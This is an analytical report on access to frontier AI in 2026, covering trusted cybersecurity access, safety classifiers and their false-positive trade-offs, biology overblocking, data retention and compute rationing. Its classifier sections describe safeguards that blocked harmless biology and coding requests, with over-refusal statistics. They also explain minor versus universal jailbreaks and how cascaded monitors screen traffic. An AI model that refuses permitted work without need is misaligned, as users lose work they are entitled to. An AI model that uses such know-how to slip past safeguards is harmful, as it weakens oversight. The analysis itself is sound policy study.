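Defenders did best where they could repair their own code. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic and its partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic gave no total for the partners' fixes.

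Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported these figures for high- and critical-severity flaws:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
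| Real flaws that the checkers also rated as serious | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Nobody had checked some of the reported flaws, because certain maintainers asked to receive them directly. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Across all severities, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's count of 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%.

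Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds it suspicious that so few flaws had patches and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Some of this has ordinary explanations. Security researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, the project had started only the month before, and publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up, so the small number of patches also reflects a shortage of people to make them.

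A patch protects only users who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Finding flaws faster could therefore leave organizations worse off if they are slow to install patches, at least after attackers get a model like Mythos.

The early evidence supports giving a head start to companies with engineers ready to fix their own products, but for volunteer projects it mostly shows a growing backlog. Anthropic has since set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion for defenders. Both companies are offering credits for their own products, though. Models can help write patches, but people still have to review them, and Anthropic describes a shortage of human time.

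How long defenders keep their head start depends on how soon competitors build similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have them within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI seems to have been faster, and Leicht's *Cut Off* describes its GPT-5.5-Cyber as reportedly similar to Mythos in ability. OpenAI restricted its model too, so defenders kept their head start.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models are 6 to 9 months behind the frontier. By that estimate, counting from April 2026, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027.

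Schneier questions whether Anthropic had much of a lead. A security company called Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, but a flaw may be easier to find once someone has shown that it exists. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Anthropic probably did have a lead, though a short one. Defenders will need early access again each time a stronger model can find flaws that the last one missed.

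There is less public evidence about whether vetting works. The checks probably stop most petty criminals, who won't have a registered business and certified testers, but an intelligence service could set up a company that had both. Honest users can also lose control of their accounts. If 200 organizations each had 75 approved users, and attackers took over one account in 1,000 each year, the attackers would get 15 accounts a year even if the developer had judged every applicant correctly. Monitoring and frequent key changes would limit how long attackers could use each account, so vetting makes the most sense when combined with other protections.

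The case for giving defenders access first is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. Software companies can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. Trusted access for biologists is easier to justify as a way to keep research going under strict safeguards than as a head start against attackers.

### Who decides and who is left out

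Schneier accepts that giving Mythos to the largest software vendors first was sensible. But he objects that a private company is deciding alone which critical infrastructure gets protection first, while the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say. He also argues that 50 companies can't replace the expertise of the wider research community. Someone who understands medical devices or industrial control systems could use Mythos to attack equipment that Anthropic's engineers know little about. The June expansion into power, water and healthcare partly addresses this, but a rule that favors software with 100 million users will tend to miss specialized equipment that fewer people's lives depend on.

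Access also has commercial value. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that selective access lets both companies make money from models whose hacking abilities they consider too dangerous to release widely. That doesn't show that the danger is a pretext. Anthropic charges the same for the restricted Mythos 5.2 as for the public Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak.

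However, the companies have a conflict of interest. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, while deciding which other security firms can put Mythos in their products. OpenAI also sells security tools and controls other firms' access to its models. Even well-meaning staff might find it hard to judge a competitor's application fairly. Outsiders can't easily check for favoritism because Anthropic didn't publish a list of the 150 organizations it added in June, as SecurityWeek notes. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid giving attackers a list of targets. Several of the organizations, including the security firms Dragos and Tenable, announced their participation themselves.

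Small defenders have a harder time getting access. A penetration testing firm without a recognized credential needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers to get Red Team Access. These requirements are a reasonable check on unknown applicants, but they exclude some honest newcomers.

The companies have responded with cheaper and less direct forms of access. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organizations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidies. Products like Claude Security let customers receive fixes without access to Mythos itself. These measures help with cost and paperwork, but small organizations still depend on what the developer chooses to offer.

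Other countries are in a similar position. Leicht writes that when the first Glasswing partners became public, officials in allied capitals found only a short list of US companies. He expects access to stay limited because of security concerns, US government involvement and scarce computing capacity. People abroad benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes a product they use, but less so when the flaw is in software that only their own banks or power companies run. Leicht suggests that US allies offer cheap energy to American data centers in return for contracts that guarantee access to frontier models. This could work for countries with energy to spare, but poorer ones would have little to trade.

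The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, worries that restrictions also draw money and attention away from stronger defenses. It cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Restricting a model is compatible with improving defenses, since the delay is meant to give defenders time. But governments waste much of the delay's value if they cut spending on defense during it.

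Some selection is hard to avoid once a model is this capable. Releasing it to everyone without safeguards would immediately help attackers, and giving it to nobody would leave the flaws unfixed when another company builds such a model. The objections are therefore more convincing as arguments about who should select the users, and under what rules, than as arguments against selection.

### Published rules, appeals and outside oversight

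Anthropic's October rules improve on a partner list because applicants can see what proof they need. Publishing criteria also helps dishonest applicants prepare, but this matters less if the evidence is hard to fake, such as a listing in an independent registry. OpenAI could be similarly specific about how applicants show that they would strengthen cybersecurity.

Appeals are less developed. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps someone who forgot a document but does little for someone who thinks the decision was unfair, because the same company decides again. A panel with no stake in the security business could review such cases. A developer that suspects misuse should still be able to cut off access immediately and let the user appeal afterward, since an attack could succeed while the panel deliberated.

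Other proposals would give outsiders a larger role. Schneier calls for independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. *After Mythos*, an analysis by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes Glasswing as responsible but voluntary, and warns that little would compel the next developer to show the same restraint. The group wants independent oversight before deployment. Developers would have to submit a safety case, which sets out the evidence and reasoning for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for trusted access could cover the vetting as well as the model, for example by stating how quickly the developer expects to detect a stolen account.

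Toh and Jain's proposal for independent bodies to set the terms of access would go further, but it is difficult to find a body that is independent enough. The US government already helps review applications for Anthropic's top tier, but Leicht points out that an intelligence agency might want to learn about flaws before anyone patches them so that it could use them. An international body would have fewer such conflicts of interest, but it would have to decide which governments to trust with a powerful hacking tool, and its members would probably disagree.

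An auditor that only checked whether a company had followed its own published rules, without choosing the users, could start sooner. It could take a random sample of approved and rejected applications and see whether similar applicants got similar answers, paying particular attention to applicants that compete with the developer.

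## Setting safeguards and deciding how many harmless requests to block

Most people who use a frontier model never apply for trusted access. The developer knows little about them, so it has to judge their requests mainly by content. It uses safety classifiers for much of this screening, and they block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. The developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, or it can spend time and computing capacity on a classifier that makes fewer of both.

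### How a classifier scores a request

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example. *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how leading developers screen requests, describes a pair of classifiers, one for what the user sends and one for what the model writes back. Building and running such a system takes roughly these steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", which here means a set of rules about what the model may and may not help with.
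2. A language model generates examples from these rules, and the developer trains the classifier on them.
3. The classifier gives each new request or answer a score, for example from 0 (nothing like the prohibited examples) to 1 (very much like them).
4. If the score reaches a boundary that the developer has chosen, the system blocks the request.

Suppose a question about how computer viruses spread scores 0.05, a request to find flaws in some code scores 0.5, and a request for a working exploit scores 0.95. With the boundary at 0.7, the system blocks only the exploit request. Lowering the boundary to 0.4 also blocks the request to find flaws, although most people who ask for that are probably checking their own code.

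To choose a boundary, a developer can run the classifier on requests that people have labeled as harmless or harmful, then count the errors at each boundary. Lowering the boundary catches more misuse but creates more false positives, and raising it has the opposite effect. Some harmless requests will always score higher than some harmful ones, so no boundary eliminates both kinds of error.

### Building a better classifier

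A developer can block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones by improving the classifier so that the scores it gives programmers' and intruders' requests overlap less. Moving the boundary doesn't reduce that overlap.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's system, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the chemistry questions while resisting jailbreaks equally well. The high error rate on hard questions therefore came at least partly from using a classifier that was too small to classify them accurately.

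Larger classifiers need more computing capacity. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in the company's first evaluation. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and inference compute rose by 23.7%. Anthropic later estimated the extra compute at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.0. During a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

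Developers can save compute with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every request and passes only suspicious ones to a more thorough classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the idea to a 2001 system for recognizing objects in images. The first classifier can be a probe, a small detector that uses the main model's internal activity instead of processing the text again.

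Screening requests first can greatly reduce the compute that safeguards add. If a thorough classifier adds 24% to the compute for each request it checks, and a screen that adds 0.5% passes it only 5% of requests, the two together add 1.7% (0.5 + 0.05 × 24). But the thorough classifier can't catch harmful requests that the screen misses. If the screen misses 2% of harmful requests and the thorough classifier misses 1% of the rest, the two together miss about 3%.

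Developers can also check an answer without making the user wait for the result, as OpenAI sometimes does with its more thorough system. But a harmful answer can then reach the user before the check finishes.

### Weighing the two errors

A simple formula gives the expected cost of a setting:

N[(1 − p)·f·Cf + p·m·Cm]

N is the number of sessions and p is the share that are malicious. The false-positive rate f is the share of harmless sessions that the system blocks, and the miss rate m is the share of malicious sessions that it lets through. Cf is the loss from blocking a harmless session, and Cm is the loss from missing a malicious one.

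Take an invented service with 10 million sessions, 100 of them malicious. Its developer can choose a strict setting (f = 5%, m = 1%) or a looser one (f = 0.75%, m = 5%):

| | Strict | Looser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless sessions blocked | 499,995 | 74,999 |
| Malicious sessions missed | 1 | 5 |
| Blocked sessions per malicious one caught | About 5,050 | About 790 |

The strict setting blocks about 425,000 more harmless sessions to catch four more malicious ones. It has the lower expected cost only if a missed malicious session costs more than about 106,000 times as much as a wrongly blocked one. If a wrongly blocked session costs the user $1 in wasted time, a miss would have to cost more than about $106,000. Most online fraud does less damage than that, while an attack that shuts down a hospital could do far more. A better classifier with f at 0.75% and m at 1% would beat both settings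 whatever the two costs were, if it wasn't too expensive to build and run.

The answer also depends on p, which nobody knows exactly. With 1,000 malicious sessions instead of 100, the break-even ratio drops to about 10,600. This is a reason to use different settings for different customers, since malicious sessions are probably rarer among hospitals with signed contracts than among anonymous new accounts.

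The formula has more serious problems than uncertainty about p. An average cost per miss is a poor guide when nearly all the expected harm comes from a rare catastrophe. Suppose the only harm from a missed session is a small chance of a $10 billion disaster. If each false positive costs $1, the strict setting is worthwhile when that chance is above about 1 in 94,000. No developer can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely. A developer might also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they insure a house.

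Attackers also adapt, while the formula treats m as fixed. They reword requests, split them up and share methods that work, so a miss rate from last month's tests can soon be out of date. The most skilled attackers are the most likely both to get through and to cause serious damage, so a 1% miss rate could let through much more than 1% of the potential harm. But repeated attempts give the developer a chance to notice an attacker and close the account.

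Finally, false positives don't fall evenly on users, so a model with a low average false-positive rate can still be almost unusable for a chemist. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports tests of Claude Fable 5 by Vals AI, which compares models on practical tasks. When Vals counted refusals as failures, Fable's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA's hardest set of questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, taking it from second place to 94th.

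### Fable 5's safety margin and fallback

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how Anthropic set the boundary between allowed and blocked requests for Fable 5. The model's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for flaws in software. Anthropic also includes a safety margin of probably harmless requests, which it blocks to avoid missing harmful ones. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

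The margin also reduces the damage from some jailbreaks. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests inside the margin or slightly beyond it, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behavior. When the margin is wide, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary mostly gets help that wasn't dangerous. But a wide margin doesn't protect against a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behavior, so the developer still needs other defenses. Testers in Anthropic's bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing before launch, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short testing period.

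Fable 5 passes a flagged request to a less capable Opus model instead of refusing it, and notifies the user. It does the same for suspected distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). This fallback lowers Cf because the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. If a false positive costs 20 cents instead of $1, the break-even cost of a miss in the earlier example falls from $106,000 to about $21,000, which makes a strict setting easier to justify.

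Fable scored 93.18% on the science questions with answers from its fallback model, Opus 4.8, and would have scored 55.56% without them. The loss from using Opus was more noticeable on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a pass rate of 22.8% for the tasks that Fable did itself and 17.6% for those that its safeguards diverted to Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, so the change of model may not account for all of the difference.

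Falling back to a second model works only if that model is much less dangerous than the first. Opus models have been catching up, as Opus 5.5's cybersecurity score without safeguards showed. As the fallback model improves, it needs strong safeguards too, because otherwise an attacker loses little by being sent to it.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. This figure includes requests that Anthropic means to block, so it isn't exactly the false-positive rate, but if malicious users are rare, honest users must account for nearly all of it. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of harmless queries that Sonnet 4.5's classifiers refused, because a session can contain many queries. If each of 50 queries in a session had an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, about 2.5% of sessions would have at least one block. Anthropic's earlier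 biology classifiers also covered only a narrow set of requests related to bioweapons.

Anthropic narrowed its cybersecurity block with Fable 5.1, after a classifier it had added in response to a government order flagged more routine coding. Its announcement describes the improvement in one place as 60% fewer false positives and in another as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The second description is more accurate, because part of the reduction came from allowing users to search for software flaws, and blocking those searches in June was correct under the rules at the time. Anthropic still chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and its safeguards remained more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

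### Blocking almost all biology

Anthropic went further in biology, where it launched Fable 5 with almost every query blocked. It had previously blocked only bioweapons requests, but said it widened the block because well-funded attackers might want help with risky research and models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic hadn't trained its Mythos-class models for this task, but they beat specialized protein models. Similar skills could help someone design a dangerous virus.

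The boundary is especially hard to draw in biology because good and bad projects can involve the same work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only a question about isolating such a toxin can't determine how the answer will be used.

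The block also affected people asking ordinary questions about symptoms, test results and homework. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task and that the overblocking became a running joke.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the classifier. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now handle most everyday health and education questions and more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, as Anthropic acknowledged.

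The 85% reduction is hard to interpret without knowing how often the new classifier missed dangerous requests. The classifier may have been better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, as Anthropic believes, but loosening it would also have reduced fallbacks. Anthropic checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't include how often it failed to. The figure's scope is also unclear, because Anthropic applied it to all biology-related fallbacks in August but to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine with Fable 5.1. A reduction limited to those elementary requests would help patients and students but not virologists.

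### Whether broad blocking allowed an earlier release

Anthropic defends the broad block by arguing that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by "weeks or months".

The dates fit that estimate. Fable 5 came out on June 9 and the new classifier on August 7, about two months later, although the government order took the model offline for almost three weeks in between. More than 95% of sessions had no fallback, and a delay would have made those users wait for the fix to a problem that didn't affect them. Biologists had some tasks interrupted, but otherwise didn't lose much compared with a delay, because the fallback gave them Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, which they would have kept using if Fable 5 had been delayed.

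Waiting might also have taken longer than two months. Real users ask questions that testers don't think of, and Anthropic says the data it keeps from Fable sessions helps it reduce false positives. If the August classifier relied heavily on that data, the company couldn't have built one as good by August without releasing the model.

But Anthropic compares only two options, when it could also have started working on the safeguards earlier. The August rules made exceptions for things like explaining lab results, and Anthropic could have foreseen without Fable's usage data that patients would ask about those. In cybersecurity, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards only in the month before launch, which suggests that staffing decisions partly determined how much of that work it finished by June. Anthropic's own planning probably caused some of the apparent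 trade-off between precision and speed.

Releasing earlier also gave attackers earlier access to a model with new safeguards. This is only a modest objection, because the broad block limited that risk and a precise classifier would also have had undiscovered weaknesses. Anthropic's argument for releasing in June with a crude block, instead of holding everything back until August, is convincing. But it gets weaker the longer a group of users stays blocked, and professional biologists without trusted access were still blocked after August.

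### Data retention as a cost to businesses

Classifiers that look at one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many. With Fable 5, Anthropic therefore began keeping all prompts to its Mythos-class models, and their answers, for at least 30 days, even when customers used the models through other companies' cloud services. It promised to log any staff access to the data, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

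This was a new burden mainly for businesses, since consumer subscriptions already had a retention period. Some companies had negotiated agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned clients that the new rule overrode those agreements for Fable traffic, with no way to opt out. It also pointed out that businesses now depended on safeguards, and that Anthropic alone controlled their scope and sensitivity. Even a company that avoided Fable could have a software supplier that switched to it.

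Banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models under the rule because of their privacy obligations, and Microsoft restricted internal use, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The formula above doesn't count these losses, because a customer who never signs up has no blocked sessions to count.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a competing system, Private Safety Processing, with early customers. It looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions but sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, so the company doesn't have to keep the customer's data.

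Less than three months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. Automated systems still look for misuse, but the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. This protects privacy better, but it relies on customers to investigate their own employees honestly and competently.

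CX Today's headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* page still listed 30-day retention as the default in November 2026. Eligible customers could use the Fable models without retention for internal business applications, but only for a limited time while Anthropic introduced the new system. Real-time classifiers still applied.

Anthropic made this exception before the replacement was ready, accepting that it would be less able to detect slow attacks by the exempt customers. That is reasonable if those customers are established companies with few malicious users, and it suggests that the original rule was broader than necessary. The public evidence is also consistent with Anthropic giving up some caution to win back large customers.

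### The choice for an open-weights developer

Anthropic could loosen its biology block after two months because Fable 5 runs on servers the company controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, so its best chance to limit a dangerous skill is during training.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released through its own services on October 23, 2026, promising the weights by November 4. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as training continued, and traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept general coding tasks.

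Moonshot then compared the released version with one trained on the full data. Each model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had to get its own code to run despite the program's defenses. The full version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%, and DeepSeek's competing V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

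Even this small drop may be partly due to chance. All four scores fit a test with 21 tasks (19, 17, 7 and 18 solved), although a larger test could produce them too. If there were only 21 tasks, the removal changed the result on two of them. The released model was far better at hacking than its predecessor, so most of its ability must have come from something Moonshot left in, probably general programming skill. Removing that too would have spoiled the product, which scored 65.7% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

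Moonshot's main justification is that open-weight models shouldn't exceed the hacking ability of existing models, and that K3.1 Pro still trails closed models released at least three months earlier. It adds that open models help defenders, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. The argument about defenders is good because they wouldn't need anyone's approval to use the model.

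The comparison with closed models is weaker because the public can use those models only behind classifiers and other safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and that neither completed the institute's hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in June, while anyone could download K3.1 Pro five months later. By releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot probably increased what unvetted attackers can do with AI, though it may not have advanced AI's cybersecurity capabilities.

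Refusals are unlikely to make up the difference. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that when US and UK government testers examined Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Someone with enough computing power could also train K3.1 Pro on the kind of security material that Moonshot removed. Before it publishes another model's weights, Moonshot could test how much training it takes to restore the lost ability. If that takes only a few days, removing the data mostly inconveniences defenders, and the company would have to choose between accepting the risk and withholding the weights.

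## Dividing limited computing capacity among users

A developer that hosts its model has to supply inference compute for everyone it gives access, whereas one that publishes the weights leaves users to find their own hardware. In 2026, Anthropic and its competitors often had less compute than their customers wanted, so they had to decide whose work would slow down, stop or cost more.

### Why demand exceeds capacity

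Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will use, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains. If they buy too much, the unused servers reduce their profits, and if they buy too little, customers leave. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, would rather lose some customers for a while than bankrupt the company by overestimating demand, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026).

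Anthropic's annualized revenue then rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). If computing needs grew in line with revenue, a company that had planned for sales to double in those months would have had only 60% of the capacity it needed. It would also have struggled to buy the rest quickly. *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026) estimated in May that $65 billion of pledged capital would take 18 to 24 months to become working capacity.

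Larger models also take more computing power to run, as the AI policy expert Lennart Heim points out in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Leicht expects the newest models to keep getting more expensive, even as older abilities get cheaper. Anthropic's prices don't fit that prediction so far, since Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview and was at least as good in most cases. But lower prices encourage people to use more. Someone chatting with a model can only read so many answers in a day, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand helper agents. One customer with a big project can therefore use as much capacity as a very large number of people chatting.

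### Ways to ration

Developers usually combine several of these methods:

| Method | Who bears most of the cost | How visible it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher prices | People and organizations with less money | Obvious |
| Usage limits | Heavy users | Clear if the developer publishes the amounts |
| Peak-hour limits | People who can't move their work to another time | Clear if announced |
| Waiting lists | New customers | Obvious, though the length of the wait may not be |
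| Lower default reasoning effort | People with hard problems, especially if they don't know about the setting | Easy to miss |
| Smaller models | People whose tasks need the larger one | Clear if users choose the model, easy to miss if software does |
| Capacity reserved for large customers | Individuals and small companies | Mostly hidden in private contracts |
| Capacity reserved for research | All current customers | Mostly hidden |

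Developers can use prices to sort requests by urgency. Anthropic charges twice the normal rate for a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast. It also offered Fable 5 at half price for jobs that could wait, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026). But a bank can more easily afford faster service than a student whose need is just as urgent.

Usage limits treat subscribers on the same plan equally, but they are harder to plan around when the developer states them only as percentages. Noqta (2026) noted in July that Anthropic hadn't published what "50% of weekly usage limits" meant in tokens or messages. Users could check their balance on a dashboard, but they couldn't easily compare the allowance with a competitor's before paying.

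Peak-hour limits waste less capacity than all-day limits because people can still use otherwise idle servers at other times. In late March 2026, Anthropic tightened its limits on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time, when it is morning in New York and afternoon in much of Europe. The change was harder on support teams, which had to answer customers during the day, than on programmers who could run long jobs overnight.

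A waiting list protects service for existing customers by making newcomers wait. GitHub, which hosts software projects, paused new sign-ups for its Copilot coding assistant in April. A developer can also drop a product, as OpenAI did with its video model Sora, partly to free up computing capacity.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it gave full access immediately to customers who paid by the token and was more careful with subscribers. This makes commercial sense, because Anthropic earns more from each extra request by a customer who pays by the token, while a subscriber's fee stays the same. Later that month, Anthropic promised the US government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. This work could improve safety, but it uses the same limited supply of computing capacity.

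Developers can serve more people without turning anyone away by lowering reasoning effort or using smaller models. But users rarely see the better answer they would otherwise have received, so they may blame themselves or the model. Anthropic had this problem after it lowered the default effort in Claude Code in March. With a visible limit, users at least know that they need to wait, pay or go elsewhere. Some would prefer a slightly weaker answer to none, so it is probably best to offer them that choice when they reach the limit.

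### How monitoring and reasoning effort use up capacity

Suppose a developer has 100 units of capacity, each able to handle one task a day, and starts monitoring all of this work. Monitoring uses 20% as much capacity as the inference it watches. If x is the capacity left for users' tasks, then x + 0.2x = 100. This makes x about 83 rather than 80, because the 20% applies to the users' inference and not to the total.

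The developer then chooses a higher reasoning effort that uses 50% more tokens per task. If compute rises in proportion to tokens, the developer can now handle about 56 tasks (83.3 / 1.5), down from the original 100. To get back to 100 tasks, it would need 180 units of compute (100 × 1.5 × 1.2).

In this example, the higher effort alone would cut the number of tasks to 67, while monitoring alone would cut it to 83. A developer could therefore serve more people by lowering the effort than by switching off the monitoring, although users might notice the difference on hard tasks.

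The 20% comes from OpenAI, which estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. OpenAI added that the share varied substantially between workloads. The monitoring is another cascade, in which small detectors pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, so a workload that triggers more investigations presumably takes more compute to monitor.

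But the estimate covers only some of OpenAI's work. OpenAI monitored reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and all use of Astra with tools. Astra wasn't public yet, and a spokesperson said the estimate reflected internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT's users lost a sixth of their capacity. If monitoring at the same rate covered only a quarter of the inference in the example, about 95 units would be left instead of 83.

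eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes the overhead as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is too high. Adding 20 units of monitoring to 100 units of inference takes a sixth of the combined total, and only if the cluster does nothing except monitored inference. OpenAI said that it wouldn't pass the cost directly to customers. They could still bear some of it indirectly, if the monitoring takes capacity that OpenAI would otherwise have used to serve them or to finish a better model sooner.

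### Outages and limits in spring 2026

Anthropic had at least five outages in March, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic's madcap March*. The peak-hour limits followed, and users still faced tighter limits and periodic outages in late April. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI was trying to win over frustrated developers by presenting itself as more reliable.

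OpenAI made the same case to investors, telling them that it had expanded capacity faster than Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). The Edge Singapore reports that the note put OpenAI's 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts, three times the previous year's, and called compute "a product constraint". In a separate memo, OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's failure to secure enough capacity a "strategic misstep". OpenAI had an obvious interest in making these claims, but Anthropic's outages and limits support the general point.

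Anthropic said less about its capacity. A spokesperson denied that the company degraded its models to better serve demand, but the company declined to give on-the-record answers to Nolan's questions about the complaints. Anthropic could still have been short of capacity, because a company can limit the number of requests without changing the model. In late April, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers after acknowledging engineering mistakes in Claude Code, according to Fortune (2026).

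By May, Anthropic was getting more computing capacity. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised limits for software using its Opus models when it announced its deal with SpaceX. A separate agreement with Amazon included more inference capacity in Europe and Asia.

OpenAI rationed usage too, despite its advantage. In April it set daily limits for ChatGPT Plus subscribers to prevent very long sessions. A daily limit makes it hard to finish a big job in one sitting, while a weekly limit like Anthropic's allows that but can leave the user with no usage left for several days. OpenAI also added a $100-a-month Pro plan in April, which helped people who needed more than Plus but couldn't justify the existing $200 plan. Tech Brew lists Google among the other companies that were rationing that month.

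### The rollout of Fable 5 to subscribers

Anthropic expected demand for Fable 5 to be "very high, and difficult to predict", so it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge for it separately. The export-control order interrupted that plan after three days. The terms then changed several times:

| Dates in 2026 | Terms for subscribers |
| --- | --- |
| June 9 to 12 | Included in Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans; Anthropic had planned to continue this through June 22 and require usage credits from June 23 |
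| June 12 to 30 | Unavailable to everyone because of the government order |
| July 1 to 19 | Included in Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans for up to 50% of weekly limits |
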